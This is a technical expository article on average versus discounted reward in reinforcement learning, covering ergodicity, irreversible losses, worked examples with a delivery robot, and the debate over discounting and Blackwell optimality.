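# Average reward and discounted reward as performance measures for agents in non-ergodic and partially observable environments

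## What do the two performance measures say, and what does ergodicity guarantee?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn what to do from reward. The agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats, often with no fixed end. To compare two ways of behaving, we have to reduce each one's stream of rewards to a single number. One standard measure, the average reward, is the total reward divided by the number of steps, in the limit of an infinitely long run. The other, the discounted reward, is a weighted sum of future rewards, with less weight on later ones.

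Most of the theory that makes these measures well behaved assumes ergodicity and full observability. Ergodicity means roughly that the agent can recover from any mistake. Full observability means that the agent sees everything about its situation that affects what happens next. Hutter (2006) pointed out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that reality satisfies neither assumption, because a lost arm stays lost and an agent cannot observe everything. This raises the questions of whether, in such a world, the two measures still exist, rank behaviours sensibly and agree with each other, and whether an agent could learn to do well by either.

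### The agent, its history and the state

In step k the agent outputs an action a_k, then receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, from the history. The next observation and reward may also depend on the whole history. Hutter allows this in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* and does not use the notion of a state.

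Most of the literature makes the stronger assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees a state, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the action. A board game against an opponent with fixed habits is an example, since it doesn't matter how the players reached the current position. A stationary policy uses only the current state. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, note that some stationary policy is always optimal in an MDP, so policies with a longer memory have no advantage.

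In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the state evolves in the same way, but the agent receives only an observation whose probability depends on the state. For example, a robot's sensor might detect only whether there is a wall ahead. Two different corridors can then give the same reading, so the robot has to rely on its history, for instance by keeping a probability for each possible state.

### One reward sequence, two numbers

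The average reward over the first m steps is

U_m = (1/m)(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m),

and the average reward U is the limit of U_m as m grows without bound, if there is one. The discounted value from step k onward, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, is

V_k = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(i−k) r_i, where i runs from k to infinity.

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front makes V_k a weighted average, and a constant reward of r has value r under both measures. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) and many other papers leave this factor out, which changes the scale but not the ranking of policies. The standard choice is geometric discounting, in which the weights shrink by the same factor at each step, though any weights with a finite total would work.

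U counts rewards from the whole run, while V_k counts only those from step k onward and gives most of the weight to the nearest ones. To measure how near these are, Hutter uses the effective horizon, the number of steps after which at most half of the total weight remains. For geometric discounting, this is ln(1/2)/ln γ rounded up, which gives 14 steps at γ = 0.95 and 69 steps at γ = 0.99. This horizon is the same for every k.

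Hutter's simplest example is the alternating reward sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, whose average reward U is 1/2. If the reward at step k is 1, the discounted value V_k is (1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + γ). If it is 0, the same rewards arrive one step later, so V_k is γ/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9 these values are 0.526 and 0.474. V_k alternates between them, so it has no limit as k grows, although U exists. The gap between the two values shrinks as γ approaches 1.

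Adding ten zeros to the front of the same sequence leaves U at 1/2 but lowers V_1 from 0.526 to 0.9^10 × 0.526, or about 0.18. Adding ten million zeros would also leave U unchanged, but V_1 would be almost zero. Whether it is good that U ignores the opening steps depends on whether, in the given environment, what happens in those steps can change what comes afterwards.

When rewards are random, both definitions use expected values. The average reward of a policy from a start state s, also called its gain, is then the limit, as m goes to infinity, of the expected total reward over m steps divided by m.

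### Which states can the agent get back to?

Under a stationary policy, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain cannot leave once it enters, and in which every state can be reached from every other. The remaining states are transient, meaning that the chain may visit them for a while but eventually stops returning. An absorbing state, such as "destroyed", forms a recurrent class by itself.

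Researchers classify an MDP by the Markov chains its policies can produce. In the table, state A gives a reward of 1 per step, states B and S give 0, and the arrows show possible moves.

| Class | Condition | Small example | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Every stationary policy gives one recurrent class that contains all states | A ⇄ B; every action leaves some chance of moving and some chance of staying | Same from A and B |
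| Unichain | Every stationary policy gives one recurrent class, possibly plus transient states | S → A ⇄ B; A and B as above, no way back to S | Same from S, A and B |
| Communicating | Between any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second | A ⇄ B; the agent chooses "stay" or "go" in each | 1 from A and B |
| Weakly communicating | One closed set of states with that property, possibly plus states that are transient under every policy | S → A ⇄ B; "stay" or "go" in A and B, no way back to S | 1 from S, A and B |
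| Multichain, and not weakly communicating | Some policy gives two or more recurrent classes, and the agent cannot always cross between them | A → B; "stay" or "go" in A, only "stay" in B | 1 from A, 0 from B |

*Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lists the first four conditions side by side. Every recurrent MDP is both unichain and communicating, and every MDP that is unichain or communicating is also weakly communicating. Neither unichain nor communicating implies the other. The stay-or-go example is communicating, but it is not unichain because the policy "always stay" has two recurrent classes, {A} and {B}. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) uses a similar construction to argue that the unichain condition is too strict. Joining two separate unichain systems with one action in each direction only adds to the agent's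 options, but the combined system is generally no longer unichain.

Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish a strict and a loose use of "multichain". Strictly, it means that at least one policy produces two or more recurrent classes. Loosely, it means any MDP, and *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) accordingly counts every weakly communicating MDP as multichain. The stay-or-go example is multichain even in the strict sense, but it is harmless. For irreversible loss, the important distinction is whether the MDP is weakly communicating. If it is, a policy can always steer the process back out of a bad region after a mistake, but otherwise the agent may commit itself to a worse long-run regime with no path back (Yu and Heidt, *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, 2026).

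If every action in A carries some risk of ending up in B, and B is absorbing, then every policy eventually ends in B. The MDP is therefore unichain, and the average reward is 0 whatever the agent does. Mistakes can't lower the average reward in this case, but only because no policy can raise it above 0.

### Two meanings of "ergodic"

The word "ergodic" is more confusing than "multichain" because authors use it for conditions at opposite ends of the table. In the strong sense, the condition must hold for every policy. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* requires every policy's chain to be irreducible (all states form one recurrent class) and aperiodic (returns to a state do not follow a fixed cycle, such as every second step). Light (2024) makes the same assumption in *A Course in Dynamic Optimization*. *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov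 Decision Processes* requires irreducibility under every policy but not aperiodicity. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) do the same when they define an ergodic MDP in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, although they include aperiodicity in their definition of an ergodic Markov chain.

Ergodicity in the weak sense requires only that a suitable policy exists. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy, which is the same as the communicating condition. Informally, they call an environment ergodic "if any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Hutter, in the paper on Bayes mixtures, requires a single policy under which the agent visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, and notes that others often require more. With finitely many states,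 this is also equivalent to the communicating condition. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that an MDP is communicating exactly when every policy that gives each action a positive probability is recurrent. An agent that picks its actions at random in such an MDP will therefore keep returning to every state.

The stay-or-go example is ergodic in the weak sense but not the strong one. From here on, "ergodic MDP" means an MDP that is ergodic in the weak sense, where no action makes any state permanently unreachable.

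### How the effect of the start fades

The strong sense is the easiest to illustrate, and two states are enough. A working machine (A) earns 1 per step and breaks down with probability 0.1. A broken machine (B) earns nothing and is repaired with probability 0.3. Let μ(A) and μ(B) be the long-run shares of time spent in each state. Breakdowns and repairs must balance in the long run, so 0.1 μ(A) = 0.3 μ(B). Since the shares sum to 1, the stationary distribution is μ(A) = 3/4 and μ(B) = 1/4. The average reward is therefore 1 × 3/4 + 0 × 1/4 = 0.75.

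That calculation does not use the starting state, and the step-by-step probabilities show why. If the machine starts out broken, the probability that it is working is 0.3 after one step, 0.48 after two, 0.588 after three and about 0.745 after ten. If it starts in working order, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.84, 0.804 and about 0.752. The gap between the two cases shrinks to 0.6 of its previous size at each step, so starting in working order gives a total expected advantage of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 units of reward. Over m steps, this advantage adds at most 2.5/m to the average reward, which is 0.0025 for a thousand steps and zero in the limit.

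In a periodic chain, the probability of being in a given state may not converge, but the share of time spent there still does. If the machine switched between A and B at every step, the probability of finding it in A would alternate between 0 and 1, while the share of time spent in A would settle at 1/2. *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov Decision Processes* cites the general result that an irreducible chain's time-averaged distribution converges to the same limit from any start. Work that deals only with average reward therefore doesn't need to assume aperiodicity.

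Discounted value, by contrast, depends on the state the machine starts in. At γ = 0.9, V_1 is 0.804 if the machine starts in working order and 0.587 if it starts broken. Running the machine longer doesn't close this gap, because the weights fix how much the first few steps count. At γ = 0.99, the gap is only about 0.025. More generally, Light states that under suitable conditions, a policy's normalised discounted value tends to its average reward as the discount factor goes to 1.

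Ergodicity in the weak sense guarantees less. A single policy's average reward can still depend on the starting state, as with "always stay", which averages 1 from A and 0 from B. But the best achievable average reward is the same from every starting state. An agent that enters B by mistake and stays there for a thousand steps loses a thousand units of reward, but it can still choose "go", and the loss averages out to zero over an endless run. Early mistakes therefore don't lower the average reward in the limit, provided the agent stops making them.

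This fails outside the weakly communicating class, although the average reward still exists. According to *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the average reward from a given state is then a weighted average of the recurrent classes' average rewards, where each weight is the probability of ending up in that class. Suppose the first move leads with probability 0.3 to a region where every step gives a reward of 1, and with probability 0.7 to a region where every step gives 0. The average reward from the start is 0.3, but each individual run averages either 1 or 0 per step in the long run.

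### Ergodic states and ergodic rewards

This last example is non-ergodic in a different sense, which Baumann and colleagues define for the rewards themselves. A reward process is ergodic in this sense if, with probability 1, the mean reward over infinitely many runs at any one step (the ensemble average) equals the mean reward along any single endless run (the time average). In the example, the ensemble average is 0.3 and the time average is either 1 or 0, so the two differ.

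A process can have ergodic rewards without ergodic states, or the reverse. If every state gives the same reward, the rewards are ergodic even when the state space splits into parts that the agent cannot move between, as Baumann and colleagues note. Repeated tosses of a fair coin are an ergodic state process, but if the player wins or loses a fraction of their current wealth on each toss, the reward also depends on past tosses, and its time average and ensemble average can differ. Adding wealth to the state restores the Markov property, but wealth has no stationary distribution. A milder case is the alternating reward sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …. If every run starts with a 1, the ensemble average is 1 at odd steps and 0 at even steps, while each run has a time average of 1/2. Baumann and colleagues prove that rewards are ergodic when they depend only on state transitions, the chain is ergodic and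 the initial state is drawn from the chain's stationary distribution.

### Why exploration is safe in an ergodic MDP

An agent that does not know its environment has to try actions, some of which will be bad. In an ergodic MDP, crude exploration is enough. Hutter sketches a learner that acts at random for the first k_0 of its m steps, counts how often each action leads from each state to each other state, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if those frequencies were the true probabilities. Because the MDP is ergodic, the random phase keeps returning to every state, and the error in the estimated frequencies shrinks like 1/√k_0. The random phase wastes at most a fraction k_0/m of the run. Setting k_0 to about m^(2/3) balances the two losses, and both then shrink like m^(−1/3). In a run of a million steps, the learner would act at random for ten thousand steps, or one per cent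 of the run, and its estimation error would be on the order of one per cent.

The learner needs both of the assumptions that Hutter questioned in 2006. It can count transitions between states only if it sees which state it is in, and the random phase does little harm only if its effects can be reversed. In the A → B example, where B has no exit, a learner that picks "stay" or "go" with equal probability is still in A after ten steps with probability 1/1024. Otherwise it is stuck in B, where it earns 0 per step forever instead of the 1 per step it could have earned in A, and its accurate estimates of the transition probabilities can't help it.

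Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. Many exploration algorithms favour rarely visited states, which for a physical machine include the states in which it breaks. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover from a crash by itself. Yu and Heidt describe a robot that descends a slope too steep for it to climb back up, and they regard essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions as a multichain problem.

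## What happens to each measure when a loss cannot be undone?

In the A → B example, the agent lost all its future reward by leaving A and gained nothing. Most irreversible risks come with some benefit, so a performance measure has to weigh the two. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps, which leaves 90 points, but it passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips and ends all future deliveries. The safe route avoids the crowd but takes 20 steps, which leaves 80 points.

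To keep the algebra short, we assume that the robot receives the net points on the last step of a trip and nothing for the trip on which it is lost.

### The robot under average reward

The direct route has an expected value of 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points per trip, against 80 for the safe route. The gap per step is wider, 8.91 against 4, because a direct trip takes half as long. But these figures apply only to a single trip by a working robot. A robot that always goes direct survives 100 trips with probability 0.37 and 500 trips with probability 0.007. The crowd eventually destroys it with probability 1, and it earns 0 per step from then on. Its average reward is therefore 0, while a robot that always takes the safe route averages 80/20 = 4 per step.

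If the robot takes the direct route once and the safe route ever after, its expected average reward falls from 4 to 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. With n direct trips, it falls to 4 × 0.99^n. If the robot keeps returning to the direct route, however rarely, the average is 0.

The results above assume that the robot runs forever. Over a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the direct route yields about 5,650 points in expectation and the safe route 4,000, so a robot that will be scrapped after 1,000 steps should take the direct route through the crowd. The safe route has the higher expected total only for lifetimes longer than roughly 1,900 steps.

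### The robot under discounting

Let W_D be the discounted sum of rewards for always going direct, without the factor 1 − γ. A successful trip pays 90 points on its tenth step and puts the robot back where it started, so

W_D = 0.99 (90γ^9 + γ^10 W_D), which gives W_D = 89.1γ^9 / (1 − 0.99γ^10).

The same reasoning for the safe route gives W_S = 80γ^19 / (1 − γ^20). The two are equal when x = γ^10 solves

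9.9x² + 80x − 89.1 = 0.

The positive root is x ≈ 0.99198, which gives γ ≈ 0.9992. The direct route has the higher discounted value below this discount factor, and the safe route does above it. The effective horizon at this factor is about 860 steps, or about 1,240 steps if the horizon is defined as 1/(1 − γ), as many authors do.

| Measure | Effective horizon (steps) | Always direct | Always safe |
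|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 69 | 7.78 | 3.63 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 693 | 4.45 | 3.96 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9999 | 6,932 | 0.81 | 4.00 |
| Average reward | none | 0 | 4 |

The values are normalised, so all rows are in points per step. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the direct route scores more than twice as high as the safe one. The robot faces the same choice with the same numbers after every delivery, so it takes the direct route every time until it is destroyed. The calculation includes the 1% risk, but the robot lasts 1,000 steps on average, and at γ = 0.99 everything beyond step 1,000 carries less than a ten-thousandth of the total weight.

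The flip can also be understood by treating discounting as a risk that the run will end. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that a discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum in a world where some outside event ends the run with probability 1 − γ at every step, whatever the agent does. At γ = 0.99, that outside hazard is 1% per step. The crowd's hazard is 1% per ten-step trip, or about 0.1% per step, so avoiding the crowd hardly lengthens the expected run. The safe route scores higher only when the outside hazard falls to 0.08% per step, slightly below the crowd's.

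If such a hazard exists, going direct at γ = 0.99 is the right choice. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* recommends geometric discounting for this case, where γ is the agent's probability of surviving a cycle. But Dewanto and Gallagher warn that one fixed γ may misrepresent termination that depends on states or actions, and the robot's destruction depends on its actions. If nothing else threatens the robot, discounting at γ = 0.99 adds a fictitious danger ten times as large as the real one.

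### When every policy eventually fails

So far average reward has given the more sensible answer. That changes if the safe route carries even a tiny risk. Suppose it destroys the robot on 0.01% of trips. Now the robot is lost eventually on either route, or on any mixture of them, and every policy has an average reward of 0. The two routes are still very different:

| | Direct (1% risk per trip) | Safe (0.01% risk per trip) |
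|---|---|---|
| Expected lifetime | 1,000 steps | 200,000 steps |
| Expected total reward | 8,910 points | 799,920 points |
| Average reward | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | 7.78 | 3.63 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.9999 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The totals follow from the expected number of successful trips, which is 0.99/0.01 = 99 on the direct route and 0.9999/0.0001 = 9,999 on the safe one. Expected total reward is about 90 times higher on the safe route. Discounted value also differs between the routes, and the discount factor at which their ranking reverses is still about 0.9992.

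Any risk of an accident on the safe route, even one in a billion trips, would lower its average reward from 4 to 0. Both routes would then have the same average, so a robot choosing by average reward would be as likely to pick the one with the 1% risk. In the original example, average reward favors the safe route only because its risk is exactly zero, and few physical machines have an option like that.

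Dewanto and Gallagher describe the same problem in episodic tasks, which are tasks that end, such as a game. To fit these into the theory of endless runs, researchers usually add an absorbing end state with zero reward. Every stationary policy then has an average reward of 0, so the criterion can't select among them. Total reward is finite in such a model and usually does better, but it can also tie. In their three-state example, two policies both collect a total of 2 before the end, and only a finer criterion that accounts for timing separates them.

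### Replacing the robot

To use average reward for tasks with a definite end, practitioners usually remove the end. Dewanto and Gallagher replace the absorbing state with a resetting state, from which the agent returns to a starting position for a new episode. This suits a program that plays the same game thousands of times.

When a simulated walking robot falls, the environment resets and *RVI-SAC* (2024), an average-reward algorithm for deep reinforcement learning, gives the agent a penalty called the reset cost. Setting this penalty by hand is awkward, so the algorithm adjusts it automatically to keep the frequency of falls near a chosen target.

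Suppose the delivery robot's owner replaces it as soon as it is destroyed, with a penalty of c points each time. Always taking the direct route then averages (89.1 − 0.01c)/10 = 8.91 − c/1000 per step, which beats the safe route's 4 as long as c is below 4,910. The averages are informative again, but the loss is no longer permanent, because the agent can lose any number of robots and receive the same fixed penalty for each.

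Experiments suggest that agents learn to treat it that way. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compared policies trained on continuing tasks with resets against policies trained on the corresponding episodic tasks, running each for 10,000 steps. The policies trained on continuing tasks reset more often and earned more reward per step. The study also raised the reset cost from 1 to 100 for a simulated walker called Ant. Excluding the cost itself, the reward rate fell under three of the four learning algorithms, in one case from 7.13 to 4.60, which is consistent with more cautious movement. Under the fourth, it rose from 2.34 to 4.08, so the cost must affect learning in other ways too.

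Assuming that an agent can be reset makes a non-ergodic problem ergodic. That assumption does not hold for an agent with only one body and no owner to replace it.

### Several regions with no way back

With one safe route and one risky one, the robot's world has two regions that it cannot leave under some policy: the endless round of safe deliveries, and the wreck. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, divide such problems into two tasks. The agent has to steer towards the best region it can reach, and it has to do well once it is there. The standard optimality conditions for average reward have one equation for each task. Let g(s) be the best average reward from state s. Then

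g(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′|s, a) g(s′),

g(s) + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) ].

Here p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. The values h(s) measure the head start one state gives over another, like the 2.5 units the working machine had over the broken one. The maximum in the second equation runs only over actions that attain the maximum in the first.

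For the robot, g is 4 at the start of a trip and 0 for the wreck. Choosing the direct route gives 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 0 = 3.96 in the first equation. This is less than 4, so the first equation excludes the direct route before the second compares any rewards, and the 90 points have no effect. In a weakly communicating MDP, g is the same in every state, so the first equation excludes no actions.

Zurek and Chen call actions that fail the first equation "gain-dropping". They prove that in a finite MDP, the expected number of times any policy takes such actions is finite. A robot that always goes direct takes one on each trip, for an average of 100 in total, after which its gain can't drop any further.

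Because g depends on the state, a policy's average-reward score depends on where it starts. The best behaviour is still well defined in a finite MDP, because some policy is optimal from every start. But the dependence matters when the score is a mean over several possible starts. Baumann and colleagues imagine that the robot might work in either a small town or a big city, with a different risk in each. Suppose the direct route is harmless in the town, where it averages 9 per step, but has its 1% risk in the city, where it averages 0. If both places are equally likely, always going direct scores (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 and always going safe scores 4, so the policy that is certain to destroy the robot in the city scores higher. A robot that can tell the two places apart should go direct in the town and safe in the city, which scores 6.5.

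Discounted value also depends on the start, but it always exists when rewards are bounded, whereas the average reward may not exist outside finite MDPs. Hutter gives the example of alternating runs of ones and zeros, each twice as long as the last, so the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

### Rewards that do not count

If the robot stands idle for a million steps and then takes the safe route forever, it gives up 4 million points, but its average reward is still 4, just as the leading zeros left the alternating sequence's average at 1/2. Hutter calls this an "obvious fact (and problem)". *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* draws the same conclusion for policies when the rounds are independent. An agent can then behave in any way for the first k cycles, switch to the optimal policy, and get the same average as an agent that was optimal all along.

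In a world with irreversible losses, early steps affect the average reward only by influencing which region the agent ends up in. The rewards it earns on the way there do not affect the average. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, therefore optimise the average first and then the bias, which is the total amount by which a policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its long-run average. The idle robot would rank lower at that second stage.

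Yu and Heidt's algorithm for multichain MDPs has the same defect. It divides the states into regions within which the agent can move freely, learns the best average reward in each, and then decides for each region whether to stay or leave. After finite time it produces policies with the best possible average reward, but the agent can collect little reward before it reaches its final region. Yu and Heidt added two algorithms that account for these transitional rewards, and both consistently collected more of them in experiments.

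### The agent that keeps waiting

If any finite delay is free, an agent may never have a reason to stop delaying. Hutter illustrates this with an agent that gains by waiting. In a version of his example, the agent earns nothing until it flips a switch. If it does so at step k, it earns (k − 1)/k on every later step, and it can't flip the switch again. Over a lifetime of m steps, its total reward is

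(m − k)(k − 1)/k = m + 1 − k − m/k.

An agent that runs for m steps has the highest average reward if it switches at a step k close to √m. With 10,000 steps, it should switch at step 100. It then earns 0.99 per step, and its average over the whole run is 0.98. With a million steps, it should switch at step 1,000, and its average is 0.998.

The best time to switch gets later without limit as the lifetime grows. For an endless life, switching at step k gives an average of 1 − 1/k, so waiting one more step always gives a higher average, and no policy is best. If we take the best policy for each lifetime m and let m grow, the policies converge on one that never switches and earns 0, the worst possible result.

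Hutter's original version gives the reward of (k − 1)/k only once, so the agent does best to switch at the last step. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a variant, under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", in which the agent can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. With 10,100 days to live, it should work for 100 days and then take 10,000 off. As its lifetime grows, it puts off the holiday longer, and in the limit it works forever and gets no reward.

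Whether a best policy exists can depend on whether the agent's choice is final. Xia, Guo and Cao (2020), in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*, discuss an example from Puterman's textbook with states numbered 1, 2, 3, …. In state i, the agent can stay and earn 1 − 1/i, or earn nothing and move to state i + 1. A stationary policy either stops in some state i and averages 1 − 1/i, or moves on forever and averages 0. But a policy with memory can stay for i steps in each state i before moving on. It earns 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0 and so on, and its average tends to 1, the best possible value. In the version with the switch, memory doesn't help because the agent can't collect a reward now and improve its position later.

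Xia and colleagues attribute the lack of a best stationary policy to a discontinuity in the average reward. A policy that always moves on earns an average of 0, but one that matches it in the first k states and then stops earns at least 1 − 1/k. If the average changed continuously from policy to policy, a best stationary policy would exist. The lack of one is possible only with infinitely many states, because a finite MDP always has a stationary policy with the best average.

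Geometric discounting penalizes waiting. Switching at step k has a discounted value of γ^k (1 − 1/k), which is largest when k is near 1/√(1 − γ). At γ = 0.999, the best step is the 32nd. But as γ approaches 1, the best k grows without bound, as it did with longer lifetimes, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* warns that the limit γ → 1 is prone to the same problems.

### The price of a permanent loss

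Suppose the original robot, whose safe route has no risk, can make a single delivery through the crowd. The trip takes 10 steps and has the usual 1% risk, and afterwards the robot returns to the safe route for good. How many points would the delivery have to earn to be worth making?

At γ = 0.99 the special delivery would have to bring 42 points. Most of these make up for the 10 steps that the trip takes. Only about 4 make up for the danger, because the robot has a 1% chance of losing all its future safe deliveries, and their discounted sum is 363 points. The special delivery would have to bring 80 points at γ = 0.999 and 444 at γ = 0.9999. Under average reward no number of points is enough, because a single finite reward doesn't change the long-run average, while the risk lowers it from 4 to 3.96.

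Average reward therefore correctly allows a permanent loss to outweigh any temporary gain, without anyone having to choose a discount factor. Taken literally, though, it also requires the robot to refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk for a billion points. And if the safe route has a risk of its own, a robot maximizing average reward would be indifferent to the special delivery instead of refusing it however many points it offered.

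Discounting handles that case better, since a later loss counts for less than an earlier one even when the loss is certain. A finite MDP always has a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 (a Blackwell-optimal policy), and here that policy takes the safe route. But how much the loss counts depends on γ, and the rarer the accident, the closer γ has to be to 1 before the robot avoids it. For a small risk p per direct trip, the robot prefers the safe route only if 1 − γ is below about 0.08p. At p = 1%, this gives the earlier threshold of 0.9992. If the crowd destroyed the robot on only 0.01% of direct trips, γ would have to be above 0.999992.

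## Do the standard objections to discounting hold in worlds that are not ergodic?

In these examples, the difficulty with discounting was choosing γ. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make a more basic objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. They argue that discounting does not determine which policy is best in continuing tasks, where an agent acts forever without resets, and that researchers should maximise average reward instead. Their examples include routing internet packets and controlling the temperature of a data centre. Their argument relies on the agent usually being able to recover from its mistakes, as it can in tasks like these.

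### Why there may be no best policy

An optimisation problem consists of a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate a single number, but discounted value gives a policy one number per state. Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Comparing policies this way gives only a partial order, because neither of two policies ranks above the other if each is better from some states.

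If the agent can follow any policy, the partial order does no harm, because a single policy is best from every state. But many problems have too many states for a table with an entry for each. Practitioners then use function approximation, in which a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, often a neural network, computes the action from the state. Such a formula can represent only some policies, and usually not the one that is best from every state.

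Suppose there are two states, A and B, and a coin toss picks the next state whatever the agent does. Action x earns 1 in A and 0 in B, while action y earns 0 in A and 0.9 in B. The agent should obviously choose x in A and y in B. But suppose its formula is so coarse that it has to act the same way in both states. At γ = 0.9, the normalised discounted values are:

| Policy | From A | From B | Average reward |
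|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Always y | 0.405 | 0.495 | 0.45 |

Always choosing x is better than always choosing y from state A, but worse from state B. Randomising between them doesn't help, because a higher probability of x raises the value from A and lowers it from B. No representable policy is therefore best from both states, although x clearly has the higher average reward. The same conflict can arise when the agent cannot observe which state it is in.

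### Averaging the discounted values

We can still get a single number for each policy by taking a weighted average of its discounted values over the states. Naik and colleagues reject weighting each state by the probability of starting there, because a long-lived agent may never see its start states again, and these weights would give too much importance to the beginning of its life. Any other fixed weights would amount to evaluating the agent in a problem with a different start. They argue that the natural choice is the stationary distribution d, which weights each state by the share of time the policy spends there.

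With these weights, γ drops out. Let r(s) be the expected reward in state s under the policy, P(s, s′) the probability of moving from s to s′, and g the average reward. The discounted values satisfy

V(s) = (1 − γ) r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′).

Multiply both sides by d(s) and sum over s. The reward term becomes (1 − γ)g. Because d is stationary, a state drawn from d is followed by a state with the same distribution, so the last term becomes γ Σ d(s) V(s). Writing X for Σ d(s) V(s), we get

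X = (1 − γ) g + γX, and therefore X = g.

In the example, each state has a weight of 1/2, so the weighted mean of 0.55 and 0.45 is 0.5. The result holds for every γ below 1, and for any other discounting scheme whose weights have a finite sum and don't depend on the state. If the agent starts in the stationary distribution, its expected reward is g at every step, so the weighting of the steps makes no difference.

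### The two-choice MDP

For some values of γ, an algorithm that maximises discounted value does not maximise average reward. Naik and colleagues show this with an MDP that offers a choice only in state 0. Going left earns 1 immediately, and going right earns 2 after five steps.

Suppose that both routes return to state 0 after five steps, and that the reward arrives on the first step of the left loop and the fifth step of the right loop. The average rewards are then 1/5 and 2/5. The discounted values from state 0 are

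V_left = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ^5) and V_right = 2γ^4 (1 − γ) / (1 − γ^5).

Going right has the higher value if 2γ^4 is greater than 1, which means that γ is above 0.841.

| γ | Left, from state 0 | Right, from state 0 | Left, mean over its loop | Right, mean over its loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.297 | 0.244 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.244 | 0.320 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.204 | 0.392 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

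The loop means confirm the identity, and the mean is higher for the right loop even at γ = 0.8. But two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the discounted value of each action in the current state and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate, so at γ = 0.8 they would go left. The right loop has the higher mean because it includes states shortly before the reward, where the value rises to 0.595, and a comparison made only at state 0 leaves those states out. γ is therefore part of the problem these algorithms solve, not just a setting that affects how they solve it.

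### Discount factors close to 1

According to Naik and colleagues, the obvious remedy of setting γ close to 1 either gives back the average reward or is impractical, depending on whether we let γ approach 1 before or after choosing the best policy. If we let γ approach 1 separately for each policy and then compare policies, we are comparing average rewards. If we instead find the best policy for each γ and then raise γ toward 1, the best policy eventually stops changing, and the one that remains is Blackwell-optimal. The critical discount factor is the value of γ beyond which this policy remains optimal.

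In the two-choice MDP, the critical discount factor is 0.841. It would be 0.986 if both loops took 50 steps and 0.9986 if they took 500. An agent that doesn't know how long its actions take to produce rewards can't calculate this value. Dewanto and Gallagher note that finding it is hard even when the transition probabilities and rewards are available. In their grid-navigation experiment, it was about 0.83. Q-learning found worse policies with a γ below this value and learned more slowly with a γ well above it.

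To see how a Blackwell-optimal policy breaks ties, we can expand the discounted value around γ = 1:

V(s) = g(s) + (1 − γ) h(s) + smaller terms.

Here h(s) is the policy's bias from state s. For the machine that breaks down and gets repaired, the bias is 0.625 when it works and −1.875 when it is broken, which gives the earlier difference of 2.5. When γ is close enough to 1, the policy with the higher average reward has the higher discounted value, however large the difference in bias, and if two policies have the same average reward, the one with the higher bias has the higher discounted value.

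Bias also distinguishes between policies that all end in an absorbing state with zero reward. For these policies, it equals the expected total reward, so it favours a nearly safe route on which a delivery robot survives for longer. If the totals are equal, later terms of the expansion can distinguish between the policies. In 1969, Veinott turned these terms into a sequence of increasingly strict criteria, which reaches Blackwell optimality after finitely many steps in a finite MDP. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that using a γ extremely close to 1 can fail to achieve Blackwell optimality in practice, because the later terms are so small relative to the first that they are lost to limited numerical precision.

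### More than one long-run outcome

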